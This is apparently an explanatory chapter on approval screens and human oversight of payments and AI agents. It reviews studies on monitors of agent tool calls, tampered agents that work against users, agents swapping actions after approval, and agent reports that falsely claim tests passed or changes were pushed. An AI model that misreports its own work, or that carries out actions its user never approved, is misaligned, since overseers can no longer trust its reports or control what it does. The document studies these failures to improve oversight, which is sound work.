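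Election specialists disagree about whether to rely on ballot-marking devices. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, point out that voters can make mistakes with a pen or a machine, but only the machine can be hacked. Bernhard and colleagues also prefer hand-marked ballots until someone shows that voters can reliably verify printed ones. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials can audit the machines well enough to trust them, which would preserve the machines' advantages for voters with disabilities. Bernhard and colleagues object to such proposals, arguing that testing can't reliably rule out an attack.

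They also suggest having most people mark ballots by hand, a compromise that requires far less of each voter. Maryland does this, and only 1.8% of its voters use the machines. To change a close result, an attacker would have to alter a large share of those few ballots. With a 0.5% margin, voters would need to catch only 6.7% of the changes for 1% of machine users to complain, and people caught about that share without any reminder.

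Payments are harder to protect this way because the money may be gone before anyone reports the fraud. If each fraudulent request has a 5% chance of being caught, an average of 19 will succeed before one is caught. A clerk who calls a supplier and exposes the fraud can protect other companies only if she tells the bank and the bank freezes the fraudster's account before they pay.

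## What an approval screen has to show

Voters caught altered ballots far more often when they had a list of the right choices to compare with the printout. An approval screen can help the clerk similarly by showing the proposed action next to what her company intended. A good screen meets five requirements, illustrated here with her payment and the AI agent's request to send report.csv to an auditor.

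| Requirement | The clerk's payment | The agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Pay $20,000 to a specific account number | Send report.csv to the auditor |
| Its consequence in the approver's terms | The money goes to an account the company has never paid | The auditor receives individual invoice rows |
| The original intention | The account number in the supplier's contract | The user's instruction to send "summary totals only" |
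| Evidence for each claim | The contract and the last payment, one click away | The recorded step that copied the rows into the file |
| Binding | The bank rejects the approval if the amount or account changes | The agent can't swap the file or recipient after approval |

The first three let the approver compare the action with the intention. The evidence lets her check that the comparison is fair. Binding is a technical guarantee that the system carries out exactly the action she saw and approved. Without it, someone could change the action after she checked it.

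### Tying the approval to the action

European law requires binding for online payments and calls it dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out how it works. The bank first has to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer then proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a password, a phone and a fingerprint. This produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee:

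code = f(secret key, amount, payee)

The regulation doesn't require a particular technology. In one common arrangement, the payer's phone holds the secret key and calculates the code. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment order it received. If a malicious program changed the account number on the way, the two codes differ and the bank rejects the payment. The bank can accept each code only once.

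An ordinary one-time code isn't tied to a specific payment, so a criminal with a fake banking page could persuade someone to enter a code for a €50 payment and use it to send €5,000 elsewhere. Dynamic linking prevents this by making each code valid only for the payment it was issued for.

The display is still a weak point. If a program made the phone show a €50 payment to the electricity company while the phone calculated a code for a €5,000 payment to a thief, the code would match the thief's payment. The regulation therefore also requires banks to protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Engineers call the principle "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the device that signs an action should itself display the action, using the same data it signs.

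Dynamic linking doesn't show the clerk whose account she is paying. If the request contained the fraudster's account number from the start, dynamic linking ensures that the money reaches the fraudster. She needs the old contract or a payee-name check to find out whose account it is.

### Making a signature readable

Cryptocurrency shows why binding an approval to an exact action is of little use if the approver can't read what she is approving. People approve a transaction by signing it with a secret key, which they keep in an app or device called a wallet. Usually no bank can reverse the transaction. Many transactions also run a program on the network, and the instructions for it reach the wallet as a long string of characters. A wallet that can't interpret the string may show it unchanged or show a short fingerprint of it. Signing it anyway is called blind signing. The signature covers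 exactly that string, but the signer doesn't know what the string will do.

In February 2025, people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed a transaction that was not what they thought it was, and thieves took about $1.5 billion.

Readable signing, which wallet makers often call clear signing, translates the string into a sentence such as "Send 500 tokens to this address". The translation should also state the consequence. Some transactions move no money but give another program permission to take any amount later. "Approve token access" describes such a transaction accurately, but "This program will be able to take all your tokens at any time" gives the signer a reason to stop.

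A screen that translates the data into readable text is only as trustworthy as the translation. The wallet should produce that translation from the data it is about to sign, using a description of how to read the data from someone independent of the request. If the description arrives with the request, a fraudster could have written both, just as a fraudster could have written the note telling the clerk that the supplier has changed banks.

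### Binding what an AI agent does

Approval of an agent's command may have to be bound to more than the words on the screen. If someone edits the script behind "python3 setup.py" after the user approves it, the approved command will do something the user never saw. Software could prevent this by fingerprinting the script when it shows the prompt and refusing to run the script if the fingerprint has changed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on "approval laundering", in which an agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved. They recommend checking the action again if any of its details change after the review.

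Purchases are harder to bind to an approval because a customer may send an agent shopping before anyone knows the price. When the final amount is unknown, the European Commission's regulation already ties the authentication to the maximum amount the payer has agreed to. Shops can currently get around this for some payments, such as subscriptions, which they can take without the customer authenticating each one. A planned EU payments regulation would limit this exception. According to Berryman's *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026), the text adopted by the Council, which represents the member states, would not let shops use it for purchases an agent makes at the customer's request. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026, but that it still had to pass a second reading in Parliament.

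A maximum amount limits the loss but doesn't record what the customer wanted. An agent told to buy running shoes, with a €200 limit, could spend the €200 on headphones. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is working on a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the customer authorised the agent to do. Those companies could then compare the purchase with the customer's instruction.

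### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much these requirements help in an experiment where 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four different screens. The fourth screen, their Cumulative Consent Ledger, explains how an agent's earlier steps bear on its next one.

For the request to send report.csv, the plain prompt shows only a short description, and the exact details on the second screen all look harmless. The third screen adds the user's instruction and a log. One log entry shows that the agent selected raw rows, but the reviewer has to notice it and connect it to the attachment.

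The ledger screen contains the same facts as the log. It quotes the user's instruction at the top and shows the file's history beside the pending email. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It highlights the supporting steps, which the reviewer can open. It doesn't label the email a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

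| Screen | Unsafe approvals | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts between the first and third screens. The benefit of arranging the facts better is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger's gain in comprehension over the log could also be due to chance.

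The evidence that the ledger saved time is somewhat better. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made checking easier. But people still took twice as long with the ledger as with the plain prompt, and they found the task much more demanding.

The ledger is worth using instead of a plain prompt only if enough of the actions are harmful. Suppose again that the approver's time costs a dollar a minute, an unsafe approval costs $5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $20. The extra 17 seconds of reading cost 28 cents per decision. Wrongful refusals also rose by 5.8 percentage points, which costs another $1.17 per decision, about four times as much as the reading. At these costs, the ledger saves money if more than roughly 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. This assumes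 that people would make errors at the same rates as in the experiment, where half the actions were harmful.

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen. For example, if an agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, merges it with another and exports the result as a PDF, a single sentence about the PDF may not make those steps clear. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases.

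The wording "was built from raw invoice rows" might also lead a reviewer to wrongly refuse a file that contains only totals, since totals are calculated from invoice rows too. It would be clearer to state that the file contains 214 individual invoices, or that it contains only three totals.

### Where the consequence statement comes from

The statements on the ledger screen were correct in the experiment, but in real use software would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls rather than relying on the agent's account of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links it to every source the agent used. The monitor then compares the pending action with the user's instruction and classes it as allowed, a violation or unknown. The unknown category keeps missing evidence from being mistaken for evidence of safety.

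In a separate test of 120 harmful actions, the monitor raised an alert for 107, missed 7 and classed 6 as unknown. It also raised false alerts for 5 of 120 harmless actions. Without the user's instruction, its detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 69 of 80 to 30 of 80, and false alerts rose to 15. Sending invoice rows to an auditor, for example, is suspicious only if the user has asked the agent not to.

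The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking turned on, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. However, in these tests the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps.

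If a statement misses a violation, the reviewer could be worse off than with no statement, because the screen would describe a harmful action in reassuring terms. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong statements. Until someone runs that test, the 24.2% figure applies only to reviewers who can rely on the statements on the screen.

### A better layout with the same number of missed errors

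*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on imperfect summaries. In its three studies, people reviewed the finished work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Magentic-UI displays a trace, a step-by-step record of its actions and its stated reasons for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

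In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and checked its work using the trace. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers to this task were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. The trace was so long and repetitive that one guessed number was easy to overlook.

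The second study replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a specification. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

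People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which is another trust heuristic. Looking up ticket prices and multiplying by four visits is a sensible way to compare them with annual passes, but it gives the wrong answer if one price is a guess. A flowchart shows the sensible plan and may omit the guess. The specification had drawbacks too. It took people the longest to use, and some felt lost because they couldn't see how the agent had reached its answer.

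For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking on a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this layout and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | New layout |
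|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People recognised errors faster with the new layout, although with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Judging from the published averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each layout. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the original trace. People were also more confident in their mistakes with the new layout.

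Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The layout made the agent's claims quicker to read but no more accurate. In the ledger experiment, by contrast, the statements were correct, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than with the log. The source of the information is a plausible explanation for this difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

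### Choosing what goes on the first screen

The approver needs enough detail to expose an error, but every extra line makes that detail harder to find. Batch payments are an extreme case. Under the EU rule, the code for a batch must match the total amount and the specified payees. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* includes a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. Another question to the EBA mentions that a single file might contain thousands of account numbers.

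If the clerk spent 5 seconds on each of 1,000 account numbers, she would need 83 minutes and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. But if she saw only the total, she couldn't tell that a fraudster had replaced one supplier's account number, because the total would be the same.

Her software could compare the batch with earlier payments and show "998 accounts unchanged, 2 changed", followed by both changed accounts in full. The other 998 would be one click away. The changed accounts must be on the first screen because few people open further details, as was seen with Chrome's certificate warnings.

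This kind of summary works because it shows where the action differs from what the approver would assume. In the agent's case, that difference is the guessed ticket price. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A line such as "No child price found, so $20 assumed" takes a second to read and could have exposed the error in several of the aquarium answers.

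The rule that picks the exceptions can also miss problems. Software that lists only changed accounts will not show a duplicate invoice sent by a genuine supplier. A company therefore needs to base the rule on the errors and frauds it has had, and occasionally have someone read a complete batch to see what the summary leaves out.

The screen should also have buttons that let the approver fix a problem they find. Several participants in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. For example, an approver who sees raw invoice rows in the attachment could choose "Send the totals only" without stopping the whole task.

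### When an agent describes its own work

Many agents finish a task with a message about what they have done, and busy users may read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the software's logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The median session with a report had about 59 actions, but the report made about four claims. On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

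A report shorter than the log has to leave things out, but the greater problem is which details it omits and which it gets wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents followed their original plan, their reports tended to match what they had done. The further the agents departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. This measure is coarse because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading and writing files. Even so, the results suggest that a report is least reliable about the sequence of work when the agent has done something unexpected, which is when the user most needs an accurate account.

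Some reports made claims that the log didn't support. One said all tests had passed, although the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. These examples don't show how often this happens. The researchers tried to measure the rate with an AI model, but its judgments matched their own reading of the logs poorly and were too favorable to the agents, so they drew no conclusion from it.

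The rule for updating odds shows why a summary from the system under review is weak evidence. Suppose the agent describes its email as "summary totals for the auditor" in 95% of harmless cases and 90% of harmful ones. In the harmful cases, it has misunderstood the file or followed hidden instructions to describe it that way. Reading the description multiplies the odds that the email is harmless by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If an independent log shows that the file contains only totals in 95% of harmless cases and 5% of harmful ones, seeing that result multiplies the odds by 19. Both screens could contain the same sentence, so the approver needs to know where it came from.

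A reviewer can still use an agent's summary to decide where to look. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing it together with the plan and the log, and linking each claim to the recorded action that supports it. For a claim about a result, such as "all tests pass", the link should lead to the action that checked the result. If no such action was recorded, the screen can show "no test run recorded" beside the claim. The clerk's software could treat the supplier's note the same way. If the supplier writes that someone has confirmed the new account by phone, the screen should show the company's own record of the call, or show that the company has none.

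## How well people catch harmful actions by AI agents

The AI company Anthropic tested how often people use the evidence on the screen when they approve commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved 1,053 paid testers whom a research firm hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one routine approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

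Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. Sending every command to both the testers and auto mode would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

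Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers may have become habituated, or they may have reasonably assumed after 50 harmless prompts that the next one was harmless too. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest and least careful from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

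### What a company's own test can show

The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer working on her company's live database. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers hadn't spent months approving the same kind of prompt. These differences affect the catch rate in opposite directions, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands people catch in their own work. The finding that software catches more than people is more robust, because developers who caught three times as many as the testers would still catch less than half as many as auto mode.

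Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers. The result also depends on which commands count as clearly dangerous. Those commands may be easier for auto mode to catch than the harmful actions agents take in ordinary work, which are often dangerous because they go further than the user wanted.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 such actions from the company's own use of the agent. Auto mode missed 17% of them, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some were included because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some of these actions. The article says this miss rate could be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The August article still advises people to review high-stakes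 changes to production systems themselves. The experiment compared auto mode with people's ordinary review of prompts, which is a lower standard than careful review.

The August article gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this experiment. The rate matters because software that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode is evidently more selective, since it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees in the earlier tests.

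Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. With manual approval, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

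In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode protects users from malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

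### Why players of a game caught more

Human reviewers did much better in a browser game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed 34% of the threats on average, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers.

The players had good reasons to be suspicious. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, they knew the game was testing them, and they lost points for approving a threat. A typical play lasted about ten decisions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones and didn't know to look for it. As the threshold formula predicts, people who expect few threats need stronger evidence before they refuse.

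If players wrongly blocked 20% of safe commands, catching 66% of threats would take a d′ of about 1.26. Claude Code users refuse at most 3% of safe commands. A reviewer with the same d′ as the players and a 3% refusal rate for safe commands would catch about 27% of threats. On these assumptions, requiring stronger evidence before refusing a command explains most of the difference between the game and the experiment. Less attention or harder commands would have to explain the rest.

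Two other experiments fall between these results.

| Who reviewed the actions | Share that were harmful or unauthorised | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Players of the browser game | 34% | 34% |
| People without a software background | 39% | 40% |
| Volunteers with a plain prompt | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 86% |

The second row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 34 people approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond their instructions. The third row comes from the agent experiment by Hossain and colleagues. In the first three rows, people were no better at catching harmful actions when such actions were more common, so the actions themselves and the way a prompt describes them must matter too.

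The game is weak evidence of how often people miss threats at work, because anyone could play any number of times and nothing real was at stake. It is more useful for comparing threats, since everyone played under similar conditions. Players missed 11.7% of the openly destructive commands but 35.0% of those that read files the agent didn't need, such as stored passwords. They did worst on commands that ran a harmful script with a familiar name, approving 52.5% of them even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. They approved 28.4% of the other commands that leaked data or ran untrusted code.

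Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time, probably because the command looked destructive. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

### How people treat prompts in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier article of its gave 93%) and suggests that many users click through reflexively. They may, but a high approval rate alone isn't proof. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts. Users who refuse 3% would refuse about 300 in 10,000, nearly all of them harmless, perhaps because they wanted the agent to do something else.

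The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. A plan is easier to judge than a command because users can compare it with what they want. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Sixty-two percent had used a mode that turns off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands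 in the other sessions and none in those, they would catch about 10% overall.

Switching off approval prompts can be sensible if the agent works on a copy of the files in an isolated environment, but elsewhere it removes the only check. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports they analysed. Some users said they accepted the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired of being asked.

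### Alerts about a compromised agent

An agent may also mislead its user without asking permission for anything. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people recruited online, who each used an AI agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the agent's information, memory or tools so that it worked against the user. They then asked participants, "Did you notice anything unusual?", and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

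With a notice at the start of the session, 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual. The rate rose to 20.0% when a small reminder accompanied each of the agent's responses. It was still only 25.0% when an alert interrupted the task as the agent produced something suspicious and people had to acknowledge it. Only 2.7% of people with the notice and 17.2% with the alert could say what was wrong.

The paper gives two sets of group sizes, about 100 people for each warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. With either set, the alert's advantage over the reminder could be due to chance. The alert and the reminder both did clearly better than the notice, which only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing.

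How much the alert helped depended on the task.

| Task | Noticed with a notice | Noticed with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can check a letter by reading it and a search result by opening the source. To check a travel price, they have to find it again somewhere else. A manipulated email agent may have deleted the evidence they would need to check its work. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to check. This agrees with the maze experiments, but the evidence is weaker because only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the researchers didn't vary how hard checking was within a task.

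Participants described several shortcuts. Some concentrated so hard on the task that they forgot about security. Others checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Some saw a risk but accepted it because the agent was so useful, while others assumed that an agent that did good work must also be safe. Some became less careful as the work went well, including a teacher who used to think that AI needed double or triple checking but decided that "this was just fine".

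The last shortcut was to treat the warnings themselves as a sign of safety. People who missed the attack often trusted AI agents more after the experiment, and the increase was larger with the reminder or the alert than with the notice. One participant said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who had noticed nothing rated the system as more pleasant than those who had noticed a problem did (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). A company that judged its alerts by customer satisfaction could therefore think they were working when they were falsely reassuring users.

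### Expertise, stress and confidence

Technical experts noticed the problem slightly less often than other participants with every type of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. In one of the two coding tasks, none of the experts noticed the problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's work and assumed it had reached its answer honestly. Expertise gave no visible protection, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that it did harm.

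Stress made no detectable difference. People who reported low stress noticed 8.35% of the attacks, and those who reported more stress noticed 8.15%. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which mental load made people worse at judging warnings. Those experiments imposed a load, whereas Li and colleagues only asked people how stressed they felt, and a person can be absorbed in a task without feeling stressed.

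About three-quarters of the participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more attacks than the rest. Recognising that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated an error in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it.

### Checks that could not have found the error

People can also work hard at checking and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in another two. In the last two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

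Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In nearly every case they had done more than run the required tests.

| Stage | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| The person did at least one extra check | 65 of 71 |
| A check addressed a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26, plus 2 found in other ways |

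In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. Neither would reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the resulting balance should be zero. A person has to ask how the code might be wrong to think of that test. In another five tasks, people produced the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

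People were usually confident even when they had missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that a clearer layout made people more confident in their mistakes. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), possibly reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their clicks and test runs could therefore overrate those who were active but not careful.

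Programming skill did help here. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. These results are compatible with the experts' poor results in Li and colleagues' study, because a good programmer can find a fault in code by reading it, but programming skill is less useful for discovering that someone has tampered with the agent's sources.

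After the third task, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they were no more likely to do extra checks than before. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the result suggests that similar feedback would help people who approve an agent's work, who seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong.

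A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. All these figures probably overstate how often reviewers would normally fix defects, because the agent's code was wrong in two tasks out of three.

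### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Oversight can also improve decisions while making people less aware of the danger. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people used eight of the sites themselves. On the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator and could stop it when they disagreed.

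Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulations an average of 85% of the time when overseeing the agent, compared with 72% when working alone. They did better when overseeing the agent on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. Only about 11 people saw each design under each condition, so the results for single designs are rough.

Some of the improvement came from caution. People often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. Every site contained a manipulation, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

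They were also slightly less aware of the manipulations, reporting that they noticed nothing on 66% of the tasks they oversaw, against 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. "I did not even see other ones," one said. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and missed steps. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance because a product was the cheapest, and guessing left them less attention for the website.

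In an earlier phase without human oversight, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which included hidden terms, forced disclosure of personal data and an unnecessary demand to register. Overseers did worst on these five, avoiding the manipulation only 54% of the time on average. People working alone did even worse, at 33%. Operator was right to ask, but this left people with the decisions they found hardest, and they couldn't judge terms they hadn't seen.

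## Which actions should reach a person at all

The clerk can't carefully check thirty requests a day, and an AI agent may produce hundreds. A better approval prompt helps only with the requests she reads. Designers can also reduce the number of decisions that reach her by settling some before the agent starts, leaving others to software, and making many mistakes harmless or reversible.

### Sorting ten actions by reversibility and loss

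Suppose her company gives her an agent that handles files, email and purchases. How much review each action needs depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it and how much the company would lose if nobody did. The amounts below are invented.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Loss if nobody does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the company's price list | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Run it |
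| Run an unfamiliar script on a copy of the files | Yes, by discarding the copy | Almost none | Run it in isolation |
| Correct a spreadsheet that keeps old versions | Yes, in seconds | $100 | Run it, and review the day's edits together |
| Archive 200 old emails | Yes, in seconds | $500 | Run it and offer undo |
| Put paper in an online basket | Yes | None until someone pays | Run it |
| Reorder $40 of paper from the usual shop | Usually, by returning it | $40 | Apply a standing rule with a monthly limit |
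| Email a report to a client | No | $5,000 if it contains private data | Ask her, showing the recipient and contents |
| Delete old customer records | Only from a backup | $50,000 | Make a backup, then ask her |
| Pay $20,000 to a supplier's new account | Rarely | $20,000 | Ask two people, one of whom calls the supplier |
| Post the company's passwords on a public site | No | Severe | Block it |

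A standing rule is a decision that a person makes once for a whole class of actions, such as "allow up to $100 a month at this shop". In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took roughly 16 seconds to answer the plain prompt. At that rate, a person whose agent asked about 200 actions a day would spend about 53 minutes answering. If standing rules covered all but ten of those actions, she could spend two minutes on each of the ten and finish in 20 minutes.

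Isolation makes the unfamiliar script harmless. The script runs in a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the files and no network connection, so if it deletes everything, she discards the copy. But Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring, and that a task requiring the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. For example, an agent can't email a client without a network connection.

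If people notice a share u of mistakes in time to undo them, and undoing one costs R, the average loss per mistake is uR + (1 − u)L, where L is the loss from a mistake that isn't undone. For the archived emails, with u at 90% and R at $1, the average is about $51, compared with $500 if no mistakes were undone.

A second approver is worth paying for only where the first could miss something expensive. Suppose again that 5% of account changes are fraudulent and that the first person's call exposes 90% of the frauds. An independent second check that catches 90% of the frauds the first missed prevents an average loss of $90 on a $20,000 payment. On an ordinary payment of the same size, where the fraud rate is 1 in 10,000, it prevents an average loss of 18 cents. Both figures shrink if the second person relies on the first person's check, as happened at Citibank.

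An action's type doesn't always determine whether a person should approve it, since clicking a button may open a menu or place an order. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent of the same name, whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent must ask the user first. Scrolling never is, so the agent doesn't ask. Clicks are labeled "maybe", so a language model looks at each one and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

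Of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI in a study, four favoured approvals for risky actions such as payments, emails or subscriptions. Six thought adding an item to a basket didn't need approval. This matches the table, where adding an item costs nothing until someone pays.

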